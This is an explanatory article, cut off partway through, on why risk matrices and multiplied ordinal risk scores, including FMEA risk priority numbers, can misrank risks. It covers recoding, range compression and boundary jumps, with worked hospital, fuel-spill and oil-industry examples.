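# Measurement flaws in risk matrices and multiplied risk scores

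## Risk scores, risk matrices and the four kinds of scale

A risk score is a number that combines an assessor's ratings of several factors, and organisations use it to rank or sort their risks. A risk matrix is a grid with categories of likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, and each cell carries a priority level, a colour or a score. Hospitals, armed forces, transport regulators and project managers use these tools to decide which risks to deal with first and who must sign off on the rest. Since the mid-2000s, some risk analysts have argued that the usual ways of producing these numbers break basic rules of measurement, so the numbers can mislead even a careful assessor.

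### From a hazard to a score

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) divides risk assessment into five phases: choosing the factors, rating each one, combining the ratings, ranking the results and deciding what to do. The UK's National Patient Safety Agency (NPSA) designed a typical grid for health services (*Model matrix*, 2026). Its factors are consequence (severity) and likelihood, each rated from 1 to 5.

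Suppose water collects on the floor inside a hospital entrance whenever it rains. The wet floor is the hazard, a condition that could lead to harm. The assessor first names a specific outcome: a patient slips, breaks a wrist and stays in hospital an extra week. In the row for harm to patients, NPSA lists a stay lengthened by 4 to 15 days under "Moderate", which rates 3. For likelihood, the assessor chooses "might happen or recur occasionally" from five short descriptions. This is "Possible", which also rates 3. Multiplying the two ratings gives 9, and NPSA grades scores from 8 to 12 as High.

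| Consequence | Rare (1) | Unlikely (2) | Possible (3) | Likely (4) | Almost certain (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (5) | 5 Moderate | 10 High | 15 Extreme | 20 Extreme | 25 Extreme |
| Major (4) | 4 Moderate | 8 High | 12 High | 16 Extreme | 20 Extreme |
| Moderate (3) | 3 Low | 6 Moderate | **9 High** | 12 High | 15 Extreme |
| Minor (2) | 2 Low | 4 Moderate | 6 Moderate | 8 High | 10 High |
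| Negligible (1) | 1 Low | 2 Low | 3 Low | 4 Moderate | 5 Moderate |

The score becomes useful when it can be compared with another. Suppose the same assessor considers a failure of the oxygen supply that would kill a patient but "will probably never happen". The failure rates 5 for consequence and 1 for likelihood, so it scores 5 and ranks below the wet floor. The hospital enters both in its risk register, a running list of known risks, and decides who will manage each and whether to accept it. If a manager then lays matting and judges such falls "Unlikely", the wet floor's score drops to 6 and its grade to Moderate.

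Grades affect how an organisation handles hazards. At one US Air Force test complex, a hazard rated High requires the commander's approval and a review every year or whenever someone modifies the system. Whoever designs a matrix chooses the cut-offs between grades. *Risk matrix*, from New Zealand's transport agency (NZTA), has the same 25 products but starts its Extreme band at 20, so a score of 16 is Extreme for a hospital that follows NPSA but not for an operator that follows NZTA.

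### Likelihood, severity and expected loss

Likelihood can mean either a frequency or a probability, and people often confuse the two. A frequency is a number of events per unit of time, such as three falls a year. A probability is the chance, between 0 and 1, that an event happens within a stated period or on a stated occasion. NPSA prefers frequency wherever an assessor can identify one, then probability, then verbal descriptions.

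Severity is the size of the harm if the event happens. The harm may be deaths, injuries, environmental damage or financial loss, and a single matrix can compare these only if its designers have a way to equate them. *Safety Risk Matrices*, the Ministry of Defence's guidance for British defence projects, suggests converting them all to money.

Expected loss joins the two. It is the average loss, which an analyst finds by weighting each possible loss by its probability:

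expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

where each L is a possible loss and each p is its probability. If a wet floor brings, in any one year, a 20% chance of a £5,000 loss and a 1% chance of a £400,000 loss, the expected loss is £1,000 plus £4,000, or £5,000 a year. With only one possible loss, the formula shrinks to probability times loss. The multiplied score copies that product, with ratings in place of the real quantities.

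The meaning of a risk score is not fully settled. The Ministry of Defence allows a matrix cell to hold anything from a descriptive word to an expected rate of loss, such as £45,000 a year. It warns that matrices help to compare the risks of one system with each other but are poor guides to the absolute size of any of them. If scores are used only for such comparisons, a score of 9 doesn't have to represent a particular amount of harm, but it must be higher than the scores of smaller risks. Most of the published criticism tests whether scores meet this weaker requirement, using expected loss to measure the size of a risk.

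Some analysts think expected loss is an incomplete measure of risk. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that nobody can say how large a risk is without knowing how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome. He would weight each outcome by a payoff function, a formula for the decision-maker's preferences, before averaging. A town that could not survive a £10 million loss might reasonably fear a 1% chance of it more than a certain loss of £100,000, although the expected losses are equal. The objection is fair, but it doesn't support the multiplied score, which also leaves out those preferences.

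### Three common forms

The matrix owes much of its spread to two standards. One is US Military Standard 882, on system safety. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882A* (1977) already had separate headings for hazard severity and hazard probability under risk assessment. In the standard's fifth revision, *System Safety* (2012), an assessor picks one of four severity categories, from 1 for Catastrophic to 4 for Negligible, and one of six probability levels, from A for Frequent to F for Eliminated. A mishap that could kill someone and is "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item" gets the code 1C, which is rated High using a lookup table, without any multiplication. According to an NDIA presentation (NDIA is a US defence industry association), these codes replaced an earlier risk value that ran from 1 to 20.

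The other is AS/NZS 4360, the joint Australian and New Zealand standard on risk management, first published in 1995. Standards Australia's *Risk management* (2018) traces how it led to the international standard ISO 31000 in 2009. It was intended for almost anyone. Fiji adopted the text of the 1999 edition as *FJS 4360* (2004), whose scope extends to "any public, private or community enterprise, or group".

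Matrices with multiplied scores are common too. The British Civil Aviation Authority's *General aviation policy framework appendix B* uses the same five-by-five products as NPSA. Other matrices use sums. Wall reproduces a US Army matrix and describes its scores as weighted products, but the printed values are weighted sums. An "almost certain" event (5) with a "catastrophic" outcome (4) scores 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.4. Wall could find no stated reason for the coding or the weights. The International Maritime Organization also adds its two indices, and the Ministry of Defence explains why: the sum can be read as the logarithm of the risk, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities behind them.

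The risk priority number comes from failure mode and effects analysis, a method in which engineers list the ways a part or process can fail and work out what each failure would do. They rate each failure for severity, occurrence (how often it arises) and detection (how likely it is to slip past the checks), usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the three ratings. A failure rated 8, 3 and 5 gets 120 out of a possible 1,000. Krisper objects to the detection rating because easier detection can sharply lower the number even though the hazard is just as severe.

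For deliberate attacks, analysts multiply threat (the chance that someone attacks), vulnerability (the chance that the attack succeeds) and consequence (the resulting loss). If threat is 1% per year, vulnerability is 50% and consequence is £20 million, the expected loss is £100,000 a year. Security assessors seldom have such figures and often rate the factors on short scales instead. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* (Rozell, 2015) illustrates a closely related scheme with a hypothetical ranking of bioterrorism agents by accessibility, transmissibility and virulence. A further difficulty is that attackers may change their plans in response to an assessment, but the measurement problems arise even if they don't.

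### Stevens's four kinds of scale

Whether ratings can stand in for real quantities depends on the kind of scale they use. The standard terms for kinds of scale come from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, and its members still disagreed about what "measurement" meant. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed calling any assignment of numerals by a consistent rule a measurement, then asking which kind it was. He classified scales by how freely one can change the numbers without losing the information they record.

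| Scale | Example | Comparison it supports | Changes that leave it intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football players | Same or different | Any one-to-one swap |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Greater or less | Any that keeps the order |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Equal or unequal differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant |
| Ratio | Length | How many times as large | Multiplying by a positive constant |

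Each row keeps the comparisons of the rows above it and adds one. The step from interval to ratio is the easiest to miss. Ratios between Celsius temperatures depend on where the scale puts its zero. The number in 20°C is twice the number in 10°C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68°F and 50°F, and 68 is only 1.36 times 50. Lengths have a true zero, so a plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres.

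Probabilities and money losses belong on ratio scales because a 20% chance is twice a 10% chance and £2,000 is twice £1,000. The ratings in a risk matrix are ordinal. For legal claims, NPSA gives a rating of 2 to a claim below £10,000 and a rating of 4 to one between £100,000 and £1 million. A claim for £500,000 therefore has twice the rating of a claim for £5,000 but is a hundred times as large. Stevens suggested testing a scale by squaring its values and seeing whether it still serves its purpose. Relabelling NPSA's five consequence levels 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 would preserve everything that the words "Negligible" to "Catastrophic" convey, so the levels do not form even an interval scale. The numbers in the military severity categories also show only order, with 1 as the worst.

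Stevens conceded that psychologists routinely computed averages from ordinal scales, often with fruitful results. He thought that banning the practice would do no good, but he asked for caution about the conclusions. Statisticians have disputed his scheme from the start, and almost fifty years later Velleman and Wilkinson complained in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that designers of statistical software were still building on it as if the objections did not exist. They object to using the four types as rules for data analysis. Even if they are right, a ranking of risks that changes when someone renumbers the categories in the same order depends on the numbering, and rankings based on multiplied ratings can change in this way.

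### Why the tools spread, and who objected

Risk matrices and scores owe much of their success to convenience. Graves, in *Qualitative risk assessment*, an article for project managers, grants that detailed quantitative analysis is always preferable but says it is often impractical or impossible, whereas an assessor can always produce ratings, usually in far less time. Wall describes defenders who call the matrix the only option where data are "scarce or nonexistent". The Department of Defense prefers numerical rates of occurrence where they exist, but considers reliance on the verbal descriptions "necessary and appropriate" where they do not. A coloured grid is also easy to show to people outside the field, and it gives senior managers a short list instead of a mass of detail.

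By 2008 people were applying risk matrices to terrorism, highway construction, office buildings and climate change. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) credited standards such as Military Standard 882C and AS/NZS 4360 with encouraging organisations and consultants to adopt them, but found little rigorous research on whether they improved decisions. Elmontsri's *Review of the strengths and weaknesses of risk matrices* describes their spread in Britain from industry to hospitals, small firms and government. Standards bodies seem to claim less for the matrix than its users do. The 2019 edition of IEC 31010, the international catalogue of risk assessment techniques, reproduced in Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021), lists the matrix among techniques for "recording and reporting" and has a separate heading for techniques that provide a measure of risk.

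Sustained criticism of risk scoring began with the rating of risks from antimicrobial drugs in animals. In *Some Limitations of Qualitative Risk Rating Systems*, Cox, Babayev and Huber (2005) compared labels such as "high", "medium" and "low" with quantitative estimates. They showed that reasonable-looking rating systems could rank a smaller risk above a larger one, or give the same label to risks that differed by many orders of magnitude. They acknowledged that such systems appeal because they help a group reach consensus and look thoughtful. Cox's 2008 paper extended the argument to matrices, and Douglas Hubbard, who writes books on measurement for managers, brought it to a wider audience. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a post on the blog eight2late, quotes Hubbard's judgement that scoring methods are the benchmark in at least some part of most large organisations.

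Their objections concern four separate problems, all of which affect the wet floor's score of 9. First, each 3 records only a place in an order, and it is unclear what the product of two such places measures. Second, the categories give the same rating to an extra four days in hospital and an extra fifteen. Third, the two factors may depend on each other, since a very wet day could make falls both more frequent and more serious, and separate ratings do not capture this connection. Fourth, a fall can end in anything from a bruise to a death, but the assessor used one outcome, the broken wrist, to represent the whole distribution.

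## Why multiplying ordinal scores does not measure risk

The wet floor scored 9 because an assessor placed it in the third of five categories on each of two scales and multiplied 3 by 3. The argument against that multiplication has three premises, and anyone who wants to keep the score as a measure of risk would have to reject at least one of them.

### The recoding argument

The first premise is that the ratings are ordinal, meaning that the assessor put the levels in order but never said how far apart they are. The second premise, which follows from the first, is that any other numbers in the same order, such as 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, represent her judgements equally well. Replacing the numbers this way is called an order-preserving recoding.

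The third premise is that the judgements support a conclusion only if that conclusion holds under every such recoding. Measurement theorists call a comparison meaningful if it passes this test. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, credit Orlov with first applying the test to combined ordinal ratings. He asked that conclusions depend on the original information, regardless of the numbers used to record it.

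Multiplied ratings fail the test. Suppose risk A has a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 5, while risk B has 3 for both. A scores 10 and B scores 9. If the five levels are instead numbered 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, A scores 12 and B scores 16, although nobody's judgment of either risk has changed. The table adds three more numberings. Krisper lists these and the plain 1 to 5 among the ways to number a five-level scale.

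| Numbers for the five levels | A (2, 5) | B (3, 3) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 3 × 3 = 9 | A |
| 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 2 × 6 = 12 | 4 × 4 = 16 | B |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 | Tie |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 4 × 10 = 40 | 6 × 6 = 36 | A |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2 × 16 = 32 | 4 × 4 = 16 | A |

A small change in the value assigned to the middle level is enough to reverse the ranking. A scores higher than B only while that value is below about 3.16, the square root of 10. At 3.2, B scores 10.24 and A scores 10.

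Averaging or adding the ratings has the same weakness. Marichal and Mesiar compare the ratings (3, 5) with (1, 8), whose averages are 4 and 4.5. Changing 3 to 4 and 5 to 7 keeps the four ratings in the same order, but the averages become 5.5 and 4.5, so the first pair now has the higher average.

The most promising way to defend A's lead is to reject the first premise and argue that the ratings give more than an order, for example that level 5 is five-thirds as severe as level 3. That could be true of some scales, but it is a factual claim about what the levels stand for, so it needs evidence.

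### Which comparisons survive

One risk dominates another if it rates at least as high on every factor and higher on at least one. The dominant risk keeps the larger product under any recoding into positive numbers that preserves the order of the ratings. When the hospital lays matting and the wet floor's likelihood falls from 3 to 2, the old risk dominates the new one, so the drop in the score from 9 to 6 shows that the risk fell, but not that it fell by a third.

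No other ranking by products is safe if one may recode each axis separately. Write f for the recoding of likelihood and g for the recoding of severity. A outscores B when f(2) × g(5) is greater than f(3) × g(3), which is the same as

g(5) / g(3) > f(3) / f(2).

The order of the levels requires only that both ratios exceed 1. Someone can therefore make A rank higher by widening the gap between severity levels 3 and 5, or make B rank higher by widening the gap between likelihood levels 2 and 3. The same method works with any number of factors, as long as each risk scores higher than the other on at least one. To make a chosen risk rank higher, someone can take a factor on which it scores higher and widen that gap until it outweighs the differences on all the other factors.

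Pairs in which one risk rates higher on likelihood and the other on severity are common. If two risks have independent, evenly spread ratings on five-level scales, each factor has 25 possible combinations. The risks tie in 5, the first rates higher in 10 and the second rates higher in 10, giving probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The chance that the first risk rates higher on likelihood and the second on severity is therefore 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The opposite split is equally likely, so multiplication leaves the order of 32% of pairs undetermined.

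With three factors, it is easier to calculate the share of pairs whose order is determined and subtract it from 1. The first risk matches or beats the second on all three factors with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and the reverse has the same probability. Both figures include ties on all three factors, which have probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so this is added back once. The undetermined share is 1 − 0.216 − 0.216 + 0.008 = 57.6%. For three ten-point ratings, as in the risk priority number, the same calculation gives 66.8%. Real ratings are not evenly spread, and the share is higher where frequent hazards tend to be mild.

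Requiring the same recoding on both axes would settle the order of more pairs. The ratings (5, 1) would always rank above (1, 4), and a pair would stay undetermined only where both of one risk's ratings lie strictly between the other's, as 3 and 3 lie between 2 and 5. That happens in 80 of the 625 combinations, or 12.8%. But this requirement assumes that equal numbers on different lists mean equal danger, an assumption that Franceschini and Galetto (2001), in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, identify behind the risk priority number. It is hard to say what would make "Possible" on NPSA's likelihood list equal to "Moderate" on its severity list. The order of A and B would stay undetermined anyway, because the table above already recodes both axes alike.

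Marichal and Mesiar show that few formulas pass the test. If all the ratings share one ordinal scale, the well-behaved formulas that pass and treat every factor alike select a rating by its rank, such as the lowest, the median or the highest. If each factor has its own ordinal scale, a formula passes only when it depends on a single factor. Hedden and Nebel (2024) suggest thinking of each dimension of a multidimensional concept as a voter who ranks the options, and under that analogy a formula that depends on a single factor is a dictatorship.

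The theorem for separate scales assumes that ratings can take any value in a continuous range. With only five levels, a lookup table like the one in the US military standard can avoid the theorem by assigning a grade to each combination of labels. Renumbering the levels does not change these grades, so the recoding argument does not apply. The table's designer still has to decide whether "rare but catastrophic" ranks above or below "occasional and moderate". The designer cannot decide this from the ratings alone and needs other information, such as estimated losses.

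### When a product is valid

Multiplication is sound when every factor has a ratio scale, because a change of units then multiplies all the products by the same constant. An analyst who switches from annual to monthly probabilities of attack (about a twelfth as large for rare attacks) and from pounds to dollars will get different expected losses but rank them in the same order. Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, sets this test for an index, requiring that its ordering not depend on the units of its variables.

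A somewhat wider condition is enough. Suppose the numbers for each factor are a times x to the power b, where x is the real quantity, a is any positive constant and b is positive and the same for every factor. The product of two such numbers is

(a₁xᵇ)(a₂yᵇ) = a₁a₂(xy)ᵇ,

which rises and falls with xy, so the ranking is correct.

For factors that can take any positive value, no other recoding keeps every product in order. Multiplying x by some number k has the same effect on the true product as multiplying y by k, so recodings f and g that preserve the order must satisfy f(kx)g(y) = f(x)g(ky), and therefore f(kx)/f(x) = g(ky)/g(y). The left side does not involve y and the right side does not involve x, so both depend only on k. Among increasing functions, only those of the form axᵇ have this property, with the same b for both factors. Using different powers can change the ranking. If the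 likelihood numbers for A and B are squared and the severity numbers are not, B scores 27 and A scores 20.

NPSA's ratings for legal claims show how demanding the condition is. A power curve through two of them, £5,000 at a rating of 2 and £500,000 at 4, has a b of about 0.15. For the product to rank risks correctly, likelihood would have to follow the same curve. Level 2 would be a hundred times as likely as level 1, and the next three steps would be factors of about 15, 7 and 4. Probably no one has designed a likelihood scale with those steps. Equal steps, such as a factor of ten each time, are a more natural choice, but ratings of that kind are logarithms and should be added.

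### The risk priority number

The risk priority number multiplies three ranks, so it has the same problem with one more factor. In *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization*, Bowles (2005) lists faults that later critics repeat: the calculation uses ranks as if they were quantities, the resulting scale has gaps, very different failures can have the same value, and small changes affect the result unevenly.

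Multiplying ratings produces few distinct scores. A five-by-five grid has 25 cells but only 14 different products: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12, 15, 16, 20 and 25. Three ten-point ratings have 1,000 combinations but only 120 different products, a published figure that a count confirms. Every rating from 1 to 10 is either 1 or a product of 2s, 3s, 5s and 7s, so one can count the possible scores by sorting them according to how many 5s and 7s they have as factors.

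| 5s and 7s in the score | Different scores |
|---|---|
| None | 37 |
| One 5 | 24 |
| One 7 | 19 |
| Two 5s | 13 |
| One 5 and one 7 | 10 |
| Two 7s | 7 |
| Three in any mixture | 10 |
| Total | 120 |

The possible scores cluster at the bottom of the range. According to Bowles, as cited by Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, 88% of the range from 1 to 1,000 is empty, the lowest four scores span 0.4% of it and the highest four span 20%. The top score is 1,000 and the next is 900. A score of 360 may therefore look modest even though 862 combinations score less, by Wheeler's (2011) count in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*.

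Gaps between the possible scores mislead people who read a score as an amount, but they don't harm a ranking. A product of real quantities chosen from a coarse list would have gaps too. Multiplied scores also respond unevenly to a one-point change. Shebl and colleagues compare two failures that both score 192, one with a severity of 3 and the other with a severity of 8. An extra point of severity adds 64 to the first and 24 to the second. This unevenness alone is weak evidence of a flaw, because extra severity also adds more to expected loss when the event is more likely. The problem is that nobody knows whether the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 8 to 9.

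Equal scores for very different failures do more harm, because they affect the ranking itself. The scores 60, 72 and 120 can each arise in 24 ways. Franceschini and Galetto point out that severity, occurrence and detection ratings of (8, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2) both give 8. On the scales they reproduce, a severity of 8 means that the product has stopped working and the customer is very dissatisfied, while 2 means a very slight effect that does not annoy the customer. Wheeler finds a more extreme pair among the 15 combinations that score 360. One is a safety hazard that occurs without warning in about one vehicle in three, with a moderately high chance that engineers will catch it during design. The other is an equally common flaw in fit and finish that nobody can catch at that stage.

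Recoding can also change which failure comes first. Franceschini and Galetto reproduce an analysis of a cooling fan in which a motor fitted at the wrong angle is rated 6, 6 and 3, for a score of 108, and fan vibration is rated 5, 5 and 4, for a score of 100. Raising the value of level 4 to 4.5 keeps the levels in the same order but puts vibration first, by 112.5 to 108. Their own method uses only the order of the levels. When all three factors matter equally, it scores each failure by the lowest of its three ratings, so vibration comes first with 4 against 3. But the method assumes that the factors share a common scale, and it would give the lowest possible priority to a hazardous and almost certain failure that engineers were sure to detect.

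Some scales start at 0, and Krisper notes that a single lowest rating then makes the whole score 0, whatever the other ratings are. If NPSA's levels were renumbered from 0 to 4, the oxygen failure, with the highest consequence and the lowest likelihood, would score 4 × 0 = 0. A negligible event with the same likelihood would also score 0, so the scores would no longer show even that the oxygen failure is the worse of the two. Multiplying by zero is harmless on a ratio scale, where an event with zero likelihood cannot happen and so has no expected loss, but the lowest level of an ordinal scale seldom means "none".

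Engineers have proposed many formulas to replace multiplying the three ratings. Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019), in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers*, compare several by the number and spread of their values. Adding the ratings closes the gaps between scores but leaves only 28 different scores, with up to 75 combinations sharing one. Raising 3 to the power of each rating and adding the results gives 220 different scores, one for each set of three ratings regardless of order. A severity of 10 with two 1s therefore still ties with an occurrence of 10 with two 1s. Ciani and colleagues conclude that the original formula remains suitable in many real cases, since every alternative has drawbacks. But their criteria favor formulas that separate more combinations, whether or not the order is right. Without evidence about the size of the steps between ratings, the extra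 scores only break ties arbitrarily.

Wheeler would replace the product with a three-digit code that lists the ratings for severity, occurrence, and detection, in that order. Sorting by the code uses only the order of the ratings, so the ranking stays the same if the ratings are replaced with other numbers in the same order. However, a difference in severity always outweighs any difference in the other two ratings. One reader of his column objected that 811 would rank above 799, which places a rare and easily detected failure above one that is slightly less severe but almost certain and nearly undetectable. Putting severity first may be defensible for safety hazards, but it is the designer's choice.

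### Does the argument ban too much?

Velleman and Wilkinson argue against using scale types as rules because a number's type depends on the question being asked. They give the example of a statisticians' reception where the hosts handed out numbered tickets as people arrived, then drew number 126 for a prize. One guest treated the number as a label when she checked her ticket to see whether she had won. She then treated it as a count when she remarked that the room didn't seem to hold 126 people. They also cite the statistician John Tukey, who pointed out that real measurements seldom fit any type exactly. If an instrument has small calibration errors, treating its readings only as ranks discards much of the information in them.

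This is a good reply to Wheeler, who calls any arithmetic on ordinal ratings nonsense. Stevens was milder, and held that averages of ordinal data are wrong only to the extent that the steps are unequal. The recoding argument requires no ban on arithmetic. It shows what the ratings would have to be like for the conclusion that A is a larger risk than B to follow. Velleman and Wilkinson recommend much the same check, saying that analysts who reach a conclusion should then consider "whether the measurement scale it requires is reasonable to expect of those data". The guest could treat 126 as a count because she knew the hosts had numbered the tickets in sequence. Someone who ranks A above B by multiplying needs to know that both sets of levels roughly follow the same power curve, which the words in a risk matrix seldom establish.

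Tukey's point about approximation does help where scores are far apart. For example, ratings of (4, 5) and (5, 1) give scores of 20 and 5. Their order reverses only if going from 4 to 5 in likelihood multiplies the likelihood by more than going from 1 to 5 in severity multiplies the harm. An assessor may have good reason to rule that out, and then the ranking stands, but she has to judge the size of the steps in addition to assigning the ratings. For A and B, whose scores are 10 and 9, she would need to know the middle level's value to within about 5%.

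### Crude scores that predict well

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) offers a more practical defence. An improper linear model is a weighted sum whose weights nobody has optimised; they may all be equal. For graduate students at the University of Oregon, Dawes standardised test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of their previous college, then added the three together. The sums correlated at 0.48 with ratings that the faculty later gave the students. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19, although only 23 of the 111 students could be used for that comparison. Equal weights predicted better than the average human judge in all five studies Dawes tabulates.

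One of those studies closely resembles risk scoring. The experimenters gave each of a set of ellipses a value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the products. A plain sum of the three features still correlated at 0.97 with the true values, compared with 0.84 for the average judge's estimates. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) recounts Dawes's best-known example, which subtracts how often a couple argue from how often they have sex. The result was positive for 28 of 30 happy couples and for none of 12 unhappy ones.

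Even a crude product of ratings can track the true sizes of risks fairly well across a long list. Ranking by a product is the same as ranking by an equally weighted sum of logarithms, and a defender of risk scores could argue that equally weighted sums predict well. This argument has some merit, partly because one risk often dominates another, meaning that it is at least as high on both ratings and higher on at least one. With two independent, evenly spread five-level ratings, this happens in 64% of pairs. Any formula that rises with both ratings will put all of those pairs in the right order if the ratings themselves are right.

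The ranking is much less reliable at the top of the list, where managers most need it. A risk that another one dominates cannot come first under any such formula, so the candidates for first place are risks that do not dominate each other, and their order depends on the numbering. Dawes describes a similar problem in Denver's choice of a new police bullet. Policymakers could not agree on how to weight stopping power against the danger of injury, so they used equal weights. Dawes notes in a footnote that only eight bullets were not inferior to some other bullet, and that any weighting would have led to one of them. The choice among those eight depended on the weights.

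Dawes's results also depend on conditions that risk ratings often don't meet. He calls it nonsensical to add incomparable variables without standardising them first. The couples' formula avoids this problem because it compares two counts of events, whereas likelihood and severity have no common unit. He also says that weights matter little as long as the predictors are not negatively correlated, but likelihood and severity often are, because severe events tend to be rarer.

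Dawes's evidence supports the narrower claim that a crude formula may rank risks better than unaided intuition. That would make the formula useful, but not a measurement of risk. *Meaningful, useful and legitimate information in the use of index numbers* (Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025) likewise treats an index's usefulness as separate from its meaningfulness. Showing that an index is useful requires comparing its scores with outcomes, as Dawes did.

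Shebl and colleagues attempted such a comparison for failure mode and effects analysis. In 2009, two teams at two large English teaching hospitals analysed how staff prescribed, gave and monitored the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers then examined 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over three years. Thirteen matched failures on the teams' lists. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, a type of failure that neither team had listed. For the thirteen matches, the researchers found no significant correlation between the teams' ratings and those of the staff who reported the incidents. Thirteen incidents are too few for a firm conclusion, and some incidents go unreported. The study also compared severity and probability ratings separately, so it provides no evidence that multiplying them helps.

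## How sorting into categories hides and reverses differences

A designer can answer the recoding argument by giving every category exact limits, so that "Seldom" means a probability from 10% to 20%, and by using a lookup table instead of multiplying. Misrankings still occur because all risks within a category get the same rating, while two risks on opposite sides of a limit get different ratings even if they are nearly equal.

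### Range compression, boundary jumps and rank reversal

Suppose a firm sorts yearly probabilities and losses into categories whose limits are ten times apart, and assesses two risks at its warehouse.

| Risk | Probability | Probability category | Loss | Loss category | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 9% | 1% to 10% | £900,000 | £100,000 to £1 million | £81,000 |
| Theft | 11% | 10% to 100% | £110,000 | £100,000 to £1 million | £12,100 |

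The flood and the theft fall in the same loss category, although the flood would cost eight times as much. Giving the same rating to risks of very different sizes is called range compression. The two probabilities differ by only two percentage points, but a category limit lies between them, so the theft gets the higher likelihood rating. A change of category caused by a small difference is called a boundary jump. Any scheme that gives higher priority to a higher likelihood rating puts the theft first, although its expected loss is less than a sixth of the flood's. Ranking a smaller risk above a larger one is called rank reversal.

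The theft is rated the same as the flood on severity and higher on likelihood, so it dominates the flood. Dominance survives every recoding of the numbers, but as this example shows, the dominant risk can still be the smaller one. A risk is sure to be larger only if it falls in a higher category on both axes, because then both its probability and its loss must be greater. With independent, evenly spread ratings on five-level scales, one risk is higher on both axes in 32% of pairs, half of the 64% in which one risk dominates the other. Matrices that merge their cells into a few colours can reliably compare even fewer pairs. Cox wrote in a 2008 paper that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of random pairs.

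Moving a rating across a category border can change how much development effort a product needs. Under ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, engineers rate how often drivers encounter a hazardous situation. One level covers situations that most drivers encounter a few times a year, and the next covers those that an average driver encounters once a month or more. Krisper asks where the border lies, and whether it might be six times a year. He says that lowering one borderline rating can move a product from the strictest safety class to the next strictest, which halves the development effort.

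The ranking of two oil leaks that Krisper compares depends on a similar choice. A car loses half a litre every week, and a plane loses 100 litres every six months. On his four-level scales, the car rates 2 for impact and 3 for frequency ("Weekly"), so it scores 6. The plane rates 4 for impact, but its frequency falls between "Yearly" (1) and "Monthly" (2). It scores 4 and ranks below the car if the assessor chooses "Yearly", but scores 8 and ranks above it if she chooses "Monthly". The plane leaks 200 litres a year and the car 26, although Krisper gives the car's total as about 100.

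### Cox's fuel spill

Cox's best-known example of a reversal uses the matrix from US Military Standard 882C. It compares a hazard that spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour with one that spills ten pounds once a week. The small spills total 1 × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large spill. Krisper reproduces the matrix, which is shown here with the two relevant cells in bold.

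| Severity of one event | Frequent | Probable | Occasional | Remote | Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | HIGH | HIGH | HIGH | HIGH | MEDIUM |
| Critical | HIGH | HIGH | HIGH | MEDIUM | LOW |
| Marginal | **HIGH** (ten pounds weekly) | MEDIUM | MEDIUM | LOW | LOW |
| Negligible | **MEDIUM** (one ounce, five times an hour) | LOW | LOW | LOW | LOW |

The error begins when the assessor judges severity one spill at a time. A one-ounce spill is negligible, while a ten-pound spill is arguably marginal or even critical. The frequency rating should compensate, because the small spill happens 840 times as often and the large one is only 160 times as big. But both spills qualify as "Frequent", the highest level available, so the matrix reflects the difference in size and omits the larger difference in frequency.

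The reversal depends on how the assessor reads the verbal categories. If she also calls a loss of ten pounds negligible, both hazards rate MEDIUM, and the matrix hides the difference instead of reversing it. She could also treat a week's leakage as one event, and then 52.5 pounds would rate at least as severe as ten.

### Thirty petroleum engineering papers

*The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2014) examined papers from the oil and gas industry to find out whether such faults appear in practice. According to a summary in the trade magazine JPT, *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a search of the OnePetro database for "risk matrix" and "risk matrices" returned 527 papers, of which 407 dated from 2000 or later. Of these, 68 both promoted matrices as a best practice and demonstrated one. Removing papers that repeated the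 same example left 30. The sample therefore represents engineers who recommend matrices in print, and it cannot show how common a fault is among all matrices in use.

All 30 papers broke at least one of the design rules that Cox proposed in 2008. In eight of them, the colours were laid out so that a risk in a yellow cell could have a higher expected loss than risks in red cells. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a 5% chance of losing USD 250 million, which is yellow with an expected loss of USD 12.5 million. A 45% chance of losing USD 25 million is red, but its expected loss is USD 11.25 million.

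Their main example is a well in which drilling fluid escapes into the surrounding rock. The three possible bad outcomes are severe losses of fluid, trouble controlling the pressure in the well, and a blowout, which is an uncontrolled release of oil or gas. The matrix has six levels on each axis, all defined numerically. Its top loss category, "Catastrophic", starts at USD 20 million and has no upper limit, so it includes a loss of USD 50 billion, about what the Macondo blowout cost BP.

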